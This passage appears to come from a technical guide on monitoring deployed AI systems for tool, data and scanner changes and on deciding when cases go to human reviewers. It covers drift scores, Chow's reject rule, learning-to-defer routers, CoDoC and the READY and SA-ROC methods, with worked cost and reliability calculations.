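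### Do agents notice?

Agents usually notice a change that produces an error message, but they are much worse at noticing one that doesn't. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models 24 multi-step tasks and interfered with one tool call in each run. In some runs, the tool rejected the call as if somebody had renamed a parameter. In others, it returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number off by 20–60%.

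The agents reported a problem in 91.2% of trials with the renamed parameter and 58.8% of trials with the wrong result. Even the lower figure overstates their ability to detect errors, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. In a further test, Kraishan instructed two of the models to check every result, and detection of wrong results stayed at about 60%. The study counts only what an agent wrote, so a problem that an agent noticed but didn't mention counts as a miss. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

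*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) found the same split with different tests. All five agent set-ups passed all ten tests in which a tool's fields had changed. On average, they passed only five of the ten tests with out-of-date data and about four of the ten in which a tool returned nothing and gave no error. In one test, the agent had to find India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five set-ups presented it as current. For the weakest agent, automatic retries fixed most timeouts but barely helped with out-of-date data, because a retry returns the same data.

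A company needs review triggers for changes that let the system keep running without errors. A trigger that fires when a tool returns an error adds little, because the agent will probably handle the error.

### When a tool's definition changes

An agent chooses tools by reading their definitions, which include plain-language descriptions. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when these definitions change. They had a language model alter the tools on 123 servers over five rounds, with instructions to keep the old functions working, and then gave 12 models 201 tasks. A judge model scored the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 on the original tools to 6.24 after five rounds (13.7%). Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell by 14.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6's by only about 5%.

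Adding a tool lowered the agents' score by 0.96 points and rewriting a description lowered it by 0.81, while removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13. This differs from ordinary software, where adding a function is safer than removing one. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. It originally searched by city and found them all. The new definition included a note that another tool could look up station codes, so the agent used that tool and searched between just two stations. It missed the other trains, even though searching by city would still have worked.

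Liu and colleagues also ran agents on 50 real older versions of servers, where GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower than on the current versions. They take this as confirmation, but the agents did worse on older tools, not newer ones, possibly because the tasks fitted the current versions. The result does confirm that a score on one version may not hold for another. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) found that four models' success rates also shifted when the same functions had different names, groupings and argument structures.

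A trigger for tool changes should therefore compare the tool's whole definition, including its descriptions, with the version the company tested. Any difference can start an automatic rerun of a fixed set of tasks, and a person needs to look only if the results get worse. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build such tests by making one change to a simulated shop or airline and updating its tools, schemas and data to match.

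### When the agent repairs the damage

An agent may respond to an outside change by proposing a change of its own. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this for upgrades of widely used software, such as the move from Python 3.9 to 3.12. Some of these upgrades alter results without raising an error. For example, a priority level that used to print as "Priority.HIGH" prints as "3", or a sum becomes slightly more accurate and no longer matches the totals already in a ledger.

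The researchers assembled possible repairs from a menu of documented code fragments and measured how many wrong ones passed a check before release. A check on typical inputs let through 41.0% of them. Adding one test input, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, cut this to 6.5%. With a larger menu that included wrong repairs designed to look right, about 17% of those repairs still passed.

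The extra input also helped when models wrote whole programs. The share of wrong but cleanly running programs that passed fell from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for the stronger GPT-5.6-luna. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, so its figures are rough, but a better model's mistakes may be harder to catch. Running without errors is poor evidence that a repair is right, so a reviewer should ask for a test of the specific thing that changed.

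### Scanner updates and new model versions

A hospital can validate the fields in a scan's DICOM header as it would those in an invoice. It can list the scanner models, software versions and slice thicknesses on which it has tested an AI tool, and trigger a review when a new value appears. The header won't reveal every change in the image, but a new software version is an early warning that is easy to check for.

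The mammography upgrade that tripled an AI tool's recall rate is one reason to act on such a warning. The Royal College of Radiologists describes another case, in which the AI tool itself changed. After an update to software that measures lung nodules, a department ran the old and new versions on the same scans. The number of nodules detected differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to alter the follow-up. The comparison doesn't establish which version was right, and the new one may well have been better. But after an update, a nodule may appear to have grown since last year only because a different version of the software measured it.

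The College advises departments to be especially vigilant after any change to the AI model, the scanners or the image-processing software. Departments should compare outputs before and after an update, and ask suppliers how they announce updates and whether they retest performance afterwards. British regulations already require an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, CTs and other images made with ionising radiation, including the current version and year of installation. It would make sense to record the scanners' software versions alongside it, since the AI tool had not changed in the mammography case.

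A hospital can't rely on regulators to review each new version. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) explains that a maker can submit a plan for future changes with its original application. Changes that follow the plan, such as retraining on more data, need no new approval.

### Measuring drift

Some changes arrive without notice, so hospitals also watch for drift, a change over time in what goes into a system or comes out of it. Tracking accuracy would be more direct, but it requires correct answers to compare against, and *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) points out that continuous checking by hand is too expensive. Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, therefore propose measures that don't need correct answers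 right away, such as how far the tool's recent predictions have moved from those it made when the hospital started using it.

A common way to express this distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Write P for the distribution of outputs in the baseline period, Q for the recent one and M for their average:

M = ½ (P + Q)

JSD = ½ Σ P(i) log₂(P(i)/M(i)) + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂(Q(i)/M(i))

The sums run over the possible outputs i, such as "recall" and "no recall". The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no output in common. A rolling version repeats the calculation at regular intervals, such as every week, on the most recent scans.

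Suppose a breast-screening tool used to recall 16% of women and now recalls 48%, roughly the jump after the mammography upgrade. Then M is 32% recall and 68% no recall, and

JSD = ½ [0.16 log₂(0.16/0.32) + 0.84 log₂(0.84/0.68)] + ½ [0.48 log₂(0.48/0.32) + 0.52 log₂(0.52/0.68)] ≈ 0.088

A rise from 16% to 18% would give a divergence of only 0.0005. In a week with 100 scans, chance alone produces a divergence of about 0.002 on average, so the small rise would be indistinguishable from chance variation. A hospital therefore has to record the normal range of the score before it sets a threshold. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* uses such baseline ranges to decide when a signal justifies an audit of the tool's performance.

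Venugopal and colleagues show weekly divergence scores for a single scanner. After a software update in week 6, the score crossed the threshold in week 7. The team looked for the cause and, in week 8, rolled back only the affected part. They paused the AI triage tool while fixing errors in preprocessing, the step that prepares images for the model. They then retested the tool and put it back into use, and by week 10 the scores were normal. Data from one scanner isn't enough to estimate how often such alerts would be false.

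The alert also came a week after the update. If the update itself had triggered a review, the team could have tested the tool in week 6 before relying on it. Drift monitoring is best used as a backup for unannounced changes.

Monitoring images over time is good at detecting a gradual accumulation of unusual cases. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* combines a detector for single images with control charts, which raise an alarm when a measurement leaves its usual range. The detector missed about 15% of individual children's chest X-rays, but in a simulation the chart detected a switch from adults to children within a day, because many slightly suspicious images together make a strong signal.

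A drift score does not identify the cause of a change, and it can miss real harm. If an update made the tool overlook ten cancers and recall ten healthy women instead, the recall rate and the divergence would stay the same. The same calculation on invoice amounts, sorted into bands, might reveal the added tax, but only if the supplier's bills are usually steady enough for a 20% rise to stand out.

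### Structures that no rule anticipated

A supplier might change the structure of the data as well as the field names. For example, it might replace "amount" with a nested list of items, each with its own price, quantity, discount and tax rate. A strict validator will stop because the field is no longer a number. An agent told to complete the task may instead use the first price in the list, which will look like a valid amount.

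Changing whole tables in a database, such as splitting one patient table into two, seems to cause models more trouble than changing columns. *EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn questions into database queries on ten kinds of schema change, and table changes hurt performance much more than column changes. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, so today's error rates are probably lower.

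Nobody can write a rule for every possible data structure, so the safe default is to list the structures the system may process and hold all other data. An agent can write the new parser, the code that extracts the fields, for the held data. In the *Grounded Inference* (2026) design, the agent drafts the parser, runs it in an isolated sandbox and checks the output against constraints taken from the supplier's documentation. The design in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) relies more on people. An engineer writes the acceptance test, the agent works on a separate branch of the data, and the engineer reviews the result before it reaches the live system.

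The human-written test looks safer, especially when the supplier has published nothing about the change, because an agent that misunderstands the new format may write a parser and a check that share the mistake. A company can also ask the supplier to resend last month's invoices in the new format. Checking that the parser reproduces the old totals to the cent would also expose the tax error.

### Log, pause or stop

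If every change stopped the system, people would soon start approving changes without reviewing them. The servers in Liu and colleagues' study had an average of 18 published versions each. The response to a change should depend on whether it affects something the system uses and whether wrong results may already have reached someone.

| Response | Software | Imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry; work continues | A new field that nothing reads | A scanner update that changes only the operator's menus |
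| Pause; hold the affected cases until a test or a person clears them | A renamed column, amounts out of range, a new tool description or an unknown structure | A new software version on one scanner, whose scans radiologists read without the AI in the meantime |
| Full stop; also recheck results since the change | Wrong amounts have already reached the accounts | A new model version has changed measurements that doctors have used |

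The College gives an example of a response that goes beyond logging a problem but stops short of pausing the tool. If disagreement between the AI and radiologists over collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, the department could review those cases and monitor the tool more closely until it finds the cause. The department could also suspend the tool temporarily.

Eshun and colleagues suggest a policy for agent-proposed changes that depends on the type of action. The agent may retry a failed task by itself up to five times a day. Reloading a portion of past data requires one person's approval and a diagnosis confidence of at least 0.8. That threshold is a weak safeguard if the agent estimates its own confidence. The agent may never alter a database schema and can only recommend the change for a person to carry out.

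In their example of a renamed column, the agent responds to "cust_id" by proposing an update to the column mapping in its own pipeline, and one engineer approves it. Renaming the column back in the source database would be a bigger change, because it would break every program that had already switched to the new name. Nobody has yet tested this design in the field, and it depends on an accurate record of which systems use which data. Without one, neither the agent nor the engineer can tell who else a migration will affect.

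## When is a person the better choice for a case?

A person is the better choice when the harm from the mistakes they would prevent outweighs the burden of the review. To apply this test, a hospital must estimate how likely the AI and the person each are to be wrong on a given case. Detectors of unfamiliar scans and doubtful answers help only with the estimate for the AI.

### Chow's rule

The simplest rule leaves the person's mistakes out. C. K. Chow set it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for programs that can either answer a case or reject it. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 points, a review costs 2 and a right answer costs nothing. If p is the probability that the AI's best answer is right, then

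expected cost of answering = 100 × (1 − p)

cost of review = 2

The AI should answer only when its chance of error, 1 − p, is below 2/100, or 2%, because answering then costs less than a review. In general, the cut-off is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. Since the total cost is the sum over all cases, choosing the lower-cost option for each case gives the lowest total.

The same chance of error can therefore justify a review in one job but not in another. If an agent might put a new function in the wrong place and fixing that counts as a 1-point loss, a 2-point review is never worthwhile. If it might delete the wrong records, a 10,000-point loss, it should go ahead alone only if its chance of error is below 0.02%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a review cost that can vary from case to case, which would suit a hospital where a reading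 costs more at night.

The AI doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a 20% cut-off for the chance of error, it is enough to know that an answer is more than 80% likely to be right. But errors that put a case on the wrong side of the cut-off do matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class. A haemorrhage detector that is overconfident only when it answers "no bleed" could then have a stricter cut-off for that answer.

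Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the share of cases rejected at each cut-off, without knowing the correct answers. If loosening the cut-off from 2% to 3% lets through another 1,000 cases, the program should get between 20 and 30 of them wrong. But the accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the program's probabilities. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977) found that such estimates were too low when the program had to learn its probabilities from a sample.

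### When the reviewer can also be wrong

Radiologists make mistakes too, so a review really costs 2 points plus 100 times the radiologist's chance of error. Write a for the AI's chance of error on a case and h for the person's. The person is the better choice if

100a > 2 + 100h, or a − h > 2/100

What counts is now the gap between the two error rates. The AI's own error rate no longer settles the matter:

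| AI's chance of error | Person's chance of error | Cost of the AI's answer | Cost of review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 8 | 2 + 4 = 6 | Person |
| 5% | 4% | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 | AI |
| 30% | 30% | 30 | 2 + 30 = 32 | AI |

Chow's rule would send all three cases to a person, because the AI's chance of error is above 2% in each. In the last case, the scan might be too blurred for anyone to read. Review isn't worthwhile then, but a 30% chance of error doesn't justify accepting the AI's answer either. A repeat scan that added 10 points to the total but cut the AI's chance of error to 5% would bring the total down to 15, so the comparison should include options besides human review and the AI's current answer.

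The example also treats all errors alike. If a missed bleed counts as a loss of 100 points and a false alarm as a loss of 10, a "no bleed" answer with a 5% chance of error has an expected loss of 5 points, while a "bleed" answer with the same chance of error has an expected loss of 0.5. If a review has a total expected loss of 3 points, including the reviewer's mistakes, only the "no bleed" answer is worth reviewing.

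### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers when its certainty is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Researchers judge the model by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and by its error rate on those cases. The clinical agent that passed the less certain half of its diagnoses to clinicians worked this way.

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, applied the idea to a model that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina. With the best combination of uncertainty measure and threshold, setting aside the most uncertain 25% of pixels cut the error rate among the rest by about 80%. Measuring uncertainty by comparing the model's outputs on flipped and rotated copies of the image identified wrong pixels with an AUROC of 88.1%, compared with 72.2% for the repeated-runs method. Recalibrating the probabilities did not improve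 deferral.

The 80% covers only the pixels that the model kept. It doesn't measure how many errors would remain after a person traced the other quarter, and a faint vessel that is hard for the model to trace may be hard for the person too.

In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues counted both kinds of error. They used data from 3,652 patients with ovarian tumours at 20 centres in eight countries. Sixty-six doctors had judged the ultrasound images, about 14 for each examination, and tissue samples had established the correct diagnosis. The researchers could therefore use the doctors' actual readings for the cases where the AI was least certain, then score all the final answers, both the AI's and the doctors'.

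Counting only the AI's mistakes would have made abstaining on every case look like the best policy. When the doctors' mistakes were counted too, results improved as more cases went to doctors, up to a point, and then got worse. On images from types of ultrasound machine that were absent from training, the best joint systems scored about 4% higher than either the doctors or the AI alone on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. They also needed 75% less of the doctors' time. Finding the best point for a whole department is a question about its overall review rate, but the decline past that point shows that extra review can do harm even when reviewers have time for it.

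### Learning to defer

Learning to defer takes the person's accuracy into account when choosing whether to hand over a case. In the standard design, described in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), a predictor proposes an answer, and a router (often called a rejector) either uses it or asks the expert. The router should choose whichever is more likely to be right on that case, after applying a penalty for asking.

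Developers can train the predictor and the router together by giving a classifier an extra output, "defer". On each training case, they raise the score of the correct label, and they also raise the score of "defer" if the expert got that case right. A new case goes to the expert if "defer" scores higher than every label. Developers can also leave the predictor unchanged and train only the router. This two-stage design suits hospitals better because they usually can't alter a diagnostic product they have bought.

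A router that decides whether the AI or an expert handles a case must be trained on the expert's own answer to each case as well as the correct one. *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) represents each training example as a triplet of input, correct label and expert predictions. The expert's answer is often the hardest part to get. A hospital archive may hold only the final report, and if the radiologist had already seen the AI's result, that report is not an independent reading. Standard methods also assume that the expert's skill never changes, so a router trained on a new doctor's first year would keep underrating that doctor as they improved.

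With several experts, the router compares the expected cost of errors plus the fee for each. Suppose a general radiologist's time costs 2 points and a specialist's costs 4:

| Case | AI alone | General radiologist | Specialist | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pattern | 3% error: 3 | 2% error: 4 | 2% error: 6 | AI |
| Subtle fracture | 9% error: 9 | 4% error: 6 | 3% error: 7 | General radiologist |
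| Rare tumour | 25% error: 25 | 15% error: 17 | 5% error: 9 | Specialist |

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) extends this to the information each expert receives. An earlier scan might help the general radiologist a lot and the specialist hardly at all. If fetching the scan added 1 point but cut the general radiologist's error on the rare tumour from 15% to 5%, that option would total 8 points, fewer than the specialist. The router has to choose before anyone sees the extra information, so it relies on how much such information helped in past cases.

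A router that always picks the cheapest option may send every hard case to the same specialist. Tian and colleagues, whose system defers parts of an image instead of whole scans, add a penalty for uneven workloads during training. *MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) does something similar for glaucoma screening with 12 graders. One part of the router decides whether to defer, and another chooses among the graders available for that case. If nobody is available, the router keeps the AI's answer. A hospital might prefer to hold the case, since the AI is no more accurate when graders are unavailable.

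### CoDoC

The best-known medical test of deferral is CoDoC, which researchers at Google and its partners published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. An earlier preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes it as a wrapper around a diagnostic AI that cannot be modified. CoDoC receives only the AI's confidence score, not the image, and decides whether to use the AI's answer or send the case to the usual clinical process.

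Tuning CoDoC requires the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis for each past case. CoDoC estimates how common each score is for every combination of diagnosis and opinion, and smooths these estimates because a small sample leaves gaps. It then calculates whether the clinician or the AI has the advantage at each score, based on the balance between sensitivity and specificity that the hospital has set. CoDoC defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician has the advantage, which aren't necessarily those where the AI is least certain.

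The researchers replayed recorded readings from breast screening in Britain and the United States, using a different AI in the US test shown here:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: two readers, plus a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| UK: AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| UK: CoDoC | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| US: one reader | 96.7% | 84.5% | 1 |
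| US: AI alone | 86.7% | 70.0% | 0 |
| US: CoDoC | 96.7% | 90.9% | 0.47 |

The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. CoDoC would have lowered recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women while cutting the readers' work by two-thirds. The drop in false positives is 25% in the paper's summary, but about 20% when calculated from the specificities in the table. In the American test, the AI alone was far worse than the readers, yet the combination beat both, so an AI can be useful on part of the caseload even if it is weak overall. The sensitivity in the American test is uncertain because only about 30 women in the test set had cancer.

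Deferral did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. All five were more accurate than the radiologists. CoDoC still cut false positives by 5–15% for three of them, but it did not improve the two best. Even when the researchers tuned it on the test cases themselves and allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores for deferral, those two barely improved. A hospital can run the same check on its own records to see whether deferral could help before it builds a router.

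These simulations used past data in which the clinician and the AI had read each case independently, so they can't show how clinicians would react to receiving only the deferred cases. A later study of liver scarring on CT, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, similarly found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early fibrosis. Combining them cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7–92.0%.

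### A person with the AI's help

CoDoC chooses between the AI and a person working without it. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) adds a third option, a radiologist who also sees the AI's output. The Oxford team used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance, and scored 14 possible findings on each.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
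|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI assistance | 92.3% |
| Classic deferral: AI or unassisted radiologist | 92.0% |
| Deferral with the assisted option added | 97.5% |

The best router deferred 38.2% of cases. Each case is one finding on one image, so the router deferred an average of about five of the 14 findings per X-ray. If it defers the same findings each time, a radiologist still has to open every image.

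They may well be largely the same ones. A router that received only the name of the finding also reached 97.5%, and adding general image features lowered its accuracy to 94.4%. Without the image or the AI's output, a router has to make the same choice for a given finding on every X-ray, so it has learned which reader is best at each finding but not which X-rays are hard. Classic deferral could also have picked the better of its two readers for each finding, so it is puzzling that it gained nothing. The researchers suggest that the classic router overfitted the small dataset. The jump to 97.5% needs to be replicated on more data before a hospital plans around it.

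The study's "radiologist" is also a "meta-expert" that combines the answers of up to ten radiologists, because different ones read different images. Pooling hides the differences between individuals, so the study can't show whether a router would suit the one doctor on duty at night. That doctor may also be less accurate than the pooled opinion, in which case some of the router's deferrals would be mistakes.

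Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger datasets, and the assisted option again did better, with 98.8% against 95.0% for classic deferral on one and 96.9% against 95.3% on the other. The unassisted readings were real, but the researchers simulated the AI's answers and the assisted readings by randomly flipping correct answers at a rate set for each finding. The repeats therefore show that the router can exploit such differences where they exist, but are no evidence that AI assistance produces them in real doctors.

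### When the scan is unfamiliar

A router learns its error estimates from past cases, so they may not apply to a new kind of case. Suppose that on adult scans with a certain confidence score, the AI is wrong 3% of the time and the radiologist 4%. With the costs used above, the AI's answer costs 3 points and a review costs 6, so the router keeps the AI's answer. On infants' scans with the same score, the AI might be wrong 30% of the time and the radiologist 10%. The AI's answer would then cost 30 points and a review 12, but a router trained only on adult scans would still estimate 3 and 6 and keep the AI's answer.

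Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested how routers perform under such changes in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* They trained models to detect glaucoma in a collection of 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed the disease. Two of the routing methods learned when to defer, and five deferred the cases with the highest uncertainty.

The learned methods had trouble even on familiar images. Small changes in the cost setting greatly changed how much they deferred. The two-stage router had learned a shortcut and mostly deferred images with glaucoma, whether or not the AI would have misread them. With noise added to the images, it consistently deferred cases the AI had right and kept cases the AI had wrong. Most of the uncertainty methods did better, but only two of the five still worked as intended on noisy images. None of the models classified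 glaucoma acceptably on photographs from a camera not used in training, so comparing their deferral there would not have been meaningful.

That evidence comes from one dataset and two learned methods, and other studies are more encouraging. When Maganti tested the vessel-tracing model on two other collections of retinal images, its outlines got worse, but its uncertainty estimates still identified wrong pixels with an AUROC above 83%. Konuk and colleagues' joint systems still beat both doctors alone and AI alone at unseen hospitals. However, the systems needed more doctors' readings there, and the researchers warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not carry over to new data.

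### Should an OOD check come first?

A separate OOD check can run before the router and send unfamiliar scans straight to a person. The argument for this is that the router shouldn't decide these cases because its estimates are least reliable on them. Zhan instead feeds an OOD score and an image-quality score into the router along with the AI's uncertainty. That allows finer decisions, but a router can learn what a high OOD score implies only if its training cases include unfamiliar scans with known answers, and they won't include kinds of scans that nobody anticipated.

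The objection to a separate check is that it adds false alarms. It also sends people unfamiliar scans that the AI would have read correctly. Confidence scores may not help identify those scans, since *TrustLoRA* reports that right and wrong answers are hard to tell apart when images have changed in appearance.

Consider again 10,000 scans, 1% of them unfamiliar, and a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose the router would otherwise keep the AI's answer on every scan, and the error rates are those from the example of adults and infants. Each unfamiliar scan that the detector catches then saves 18 points (30 − 12), and each false alarm wastes 3 (6 − 3).

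| Detector | Saved on unfamiliar scans | Wasted on false alarms | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 90 × 18 = 1,620 | 495 × 3 = 1,485 | 135 |
| 60% sensitivity, 99.5% specificity | 60 × 18 = 1,080 | about 50 × 3 = 150 | about 930 |

The first detector has only a small net benefit. If the AI's error rate on unfamiliar scans were 20% instead of 30%, this detector would lose 765 points, while the stricter one would still save about 330. So the objection is a good reason to set a strict threshold, but not to leave out the check.

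When a whole group of patients is new, the hospital can retune the router. Dvijotham and colleagues tested an AI at an American screening centre whose patients it had not trained on, and its accuracy fell. After tuning on local cases, CoDoC deferred more of the cases on which the AI had become unreliable. The combination beat both the AI alone and the centre's readers alone, even with only 40 local cases for tuning. But someone must first notice the new group and collect correct diagnoses for it, so retuning can't protect the first few patients or help with a single unusual scan.

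## What share of cases should go to a person?

A confidence threshold determines the intervention rate, the share of cases that go to a person. If a hospital accepts an AI's answers at a confidence of 0.9 or more, everything below 0.9 goes to a person, and a higher threshold sends more cases. The rule for a single case determines when involving a person is worthwhile. But an organisation often starts with a required level of reliability and a limited number of staff, and has to find out whether those staff are enough to reach it.

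### The sum for 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong, so its reliability is 90%. The hospital sends the 200 cases the AI is least confident about to reviewers, who get 95% of them right. If the confidence score is informative, those 200 might contain 60 of the errors. The AI then keeps 800 cases and gets 760 right, while the reviewers get 190 right. Overall reliability is 950/1,000, or 95%.

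If the hospital picked the 200 cases at random, they would contain only about 20 of the AI's errors. The AI would get 720 of its 800 cases right and the reviewers would get 190 of their 200 right, for a total of 910, or 91%. Accuracy would rise by one point instead of five for the same amount of staff work.

Write c for coverage, a for the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps and h for the reviewers' accuracy on the cases they receive. Then

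reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

The table extends the example to other review rates, with invented error counts.

| Cases reviewed | AI errors among them | Reliability if reviewers are 95% right | Reliability if reviewers are 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 40 | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| 200 | 60 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| 300 | 72 | 95.7% | 94.2% |
| 400 | 80 | 96.0% | 94.0% |
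| 500 | 88 | 96.3% | 93.8% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 95.0% | 90.0% |

With the better reviewers, reaching 95% accuracy takes 200 reviews and reaching 96% takes 400. The first 200 reviews add 50 correct answers, but the next 200 add only ten and take nearly 17 hours at five minutes each. No review rate in the table reaches 97%. Reviewing every case gives lower accuracy than reviewing half, because the AI makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers would on the 500 cases where it is most confident. With the weaker reviewers, no review rate in the table reaches even 95%.

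Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. If reviewers got only 80% of the 200 uncertain cases right, overall reliability would be 92%. If they got fewer than 70% right, the hospital would do better without them, because the AI alone gets 140 of those 200 right.

### READY: choosing a rate and testing it

In practice nobody knows these numbers in advance. The clinical-audit study by Chatrath and colleagues introduced a procedure for finding them, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment):

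1. Run the agent on cases with known answers, and record its confidence and whether it was right.
2. On one part of the cases, choose the cheapest review policy that meets the reliability target.
3. Freeze that policy.
4. Test it on the remaining cases, and accept it only if the lower 95% confidence limit on reliability is at or above the target.

The last step is needed because a threshold can do well partly by luck on the cases used to choose it. When the researchers aimed exactly at the target in step 2, only 46% of the policies passed step 4. When they aimed five points higher, 95% passed. An organisation that changes the policy after seeing the test results needs new cases to test it again.

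Chatrath and colleagues applied READY to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits, using 375 audits to choose each threshold and 375 to test it. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of audits and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its audits to a person and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. Sonnet 5 sent fewer because its stated confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 68% compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

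The size of that gap depends on the target and on what counts as success. At an 80% target, the two rates were 59.2% and 41.6%. When an audit also had to be free of serious procedural faults, the rates at a 76% target were 46.9% and 41.6%.

Two other systems show how a policy can fail. GLM-5.2 sent only 41 of the 375 test cases (10.9%) to a person. Its estimated reliability of 76.2% was above the target, but the lower confidence limit of 72.5% was below it. Even perfect reviewers could not have made the policy pass, because they would have seen so few cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, which left few possible thresholds. The only one that met the target sent every case to a person.

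No clinician reviewed any cases in the study, which is its biggest weakness. The researchers assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, so no system could exceed 90% overall. At an 85% target, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to people. The review rate also depends heavily on this assumption. Averaged over all systems and a range of targets, it was 76% if reviewers were right 80% of the time, 53% at 90% and 39% at 100%.

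READY reports the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each policy would still pass. At the 76% target, this was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could compare its own clinicians' accuracy with those figures, but it probably shouldn't copy the review rates, since a 76% target allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong.

### The grey zone

READY's target is an average over the AI and its reviewers, so good reviewers can make up for poor answers that nobody checks. By calculation, Sonnet 5's unchecked answers in the test were right only about 84% of the time. A hospital that wants a guarantee about unchecked cases must set a separate target for them.

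Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, propose a method for this called SA-ROC (Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic). It applies to tests with two answers, such as cancer or no cancer. Clinicians set one target for positive predictive value and another for negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct. The software then sorts past cases by the AI's score and looks for two cut-offs:

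- The rule-in cut-off is the lowest score at which the cases from there upwards still meet the positive target.
- The rule-out cut-off is the highest score at which the cases below it still meet the negative target.

Cases between the two cut-offs are in the grey zone and go to a person. Stricter targets widen it.

Kim and colleagues compared two commercial mammography tools on 1,000 past cases, 40% of them with cancer. The first tool had the higher AUROC, 92.8% against 88.2%, and did better at targets below 95%. But when the rule-out zone could contain no cancers, the first tool cleared 167 cases and the second cleared 290. Under that requirement, the lowest-scoring cancer sets the cut-off, however well the tool ranks the others. One more cancer with an unusually low score could have reversed the result, and the researchers acknowledge that thresholds are unstable at the strictest levels.

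A looser target can let high-risk cases through because it applies to the zone as a whole. Suppose a rule-out zone holds 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer, so it meets a 99% target. If nine of those ten are among the 100 women nearest the cut-off, the risk for those 100 is 9%. The rule for a single case would very likely send them to a radiologist, but the target for the whole zone doesn't require it.

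The zones also shift with how common the disease is, because predictive values depend on it. A rule-in cut-off with a positive predictive value of 95% in Kim and colleagues' sample would be right only about a third of the time at the 1.6% cancer rate of the British screening data used to test CoDoC. The rule-out zone would look safer at that rate because fewer patients have cancer. A hospital therefore has to set its cut-offs using data from a mix of patients like its own.

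### How many error-free cases are enough?

The second mammography tool cleared 290 cases without missing a cancer, which is not quite enough to show that its error rate is below 1%.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this to find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record. For 95% confidence, set the chance to 5%:

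(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With p = 1%, n is 298.1, so it takes 299 error-free cases. The upper limit is approximately 3/n. For 290 cases the limit is 1.03%, and even that is too favourable, because the researchers chose the cut-off so that no cancer in those same cases fell below it. The formula holds only when researchers fix the cut-off beforehand and test it on new cases, as in READY.

| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
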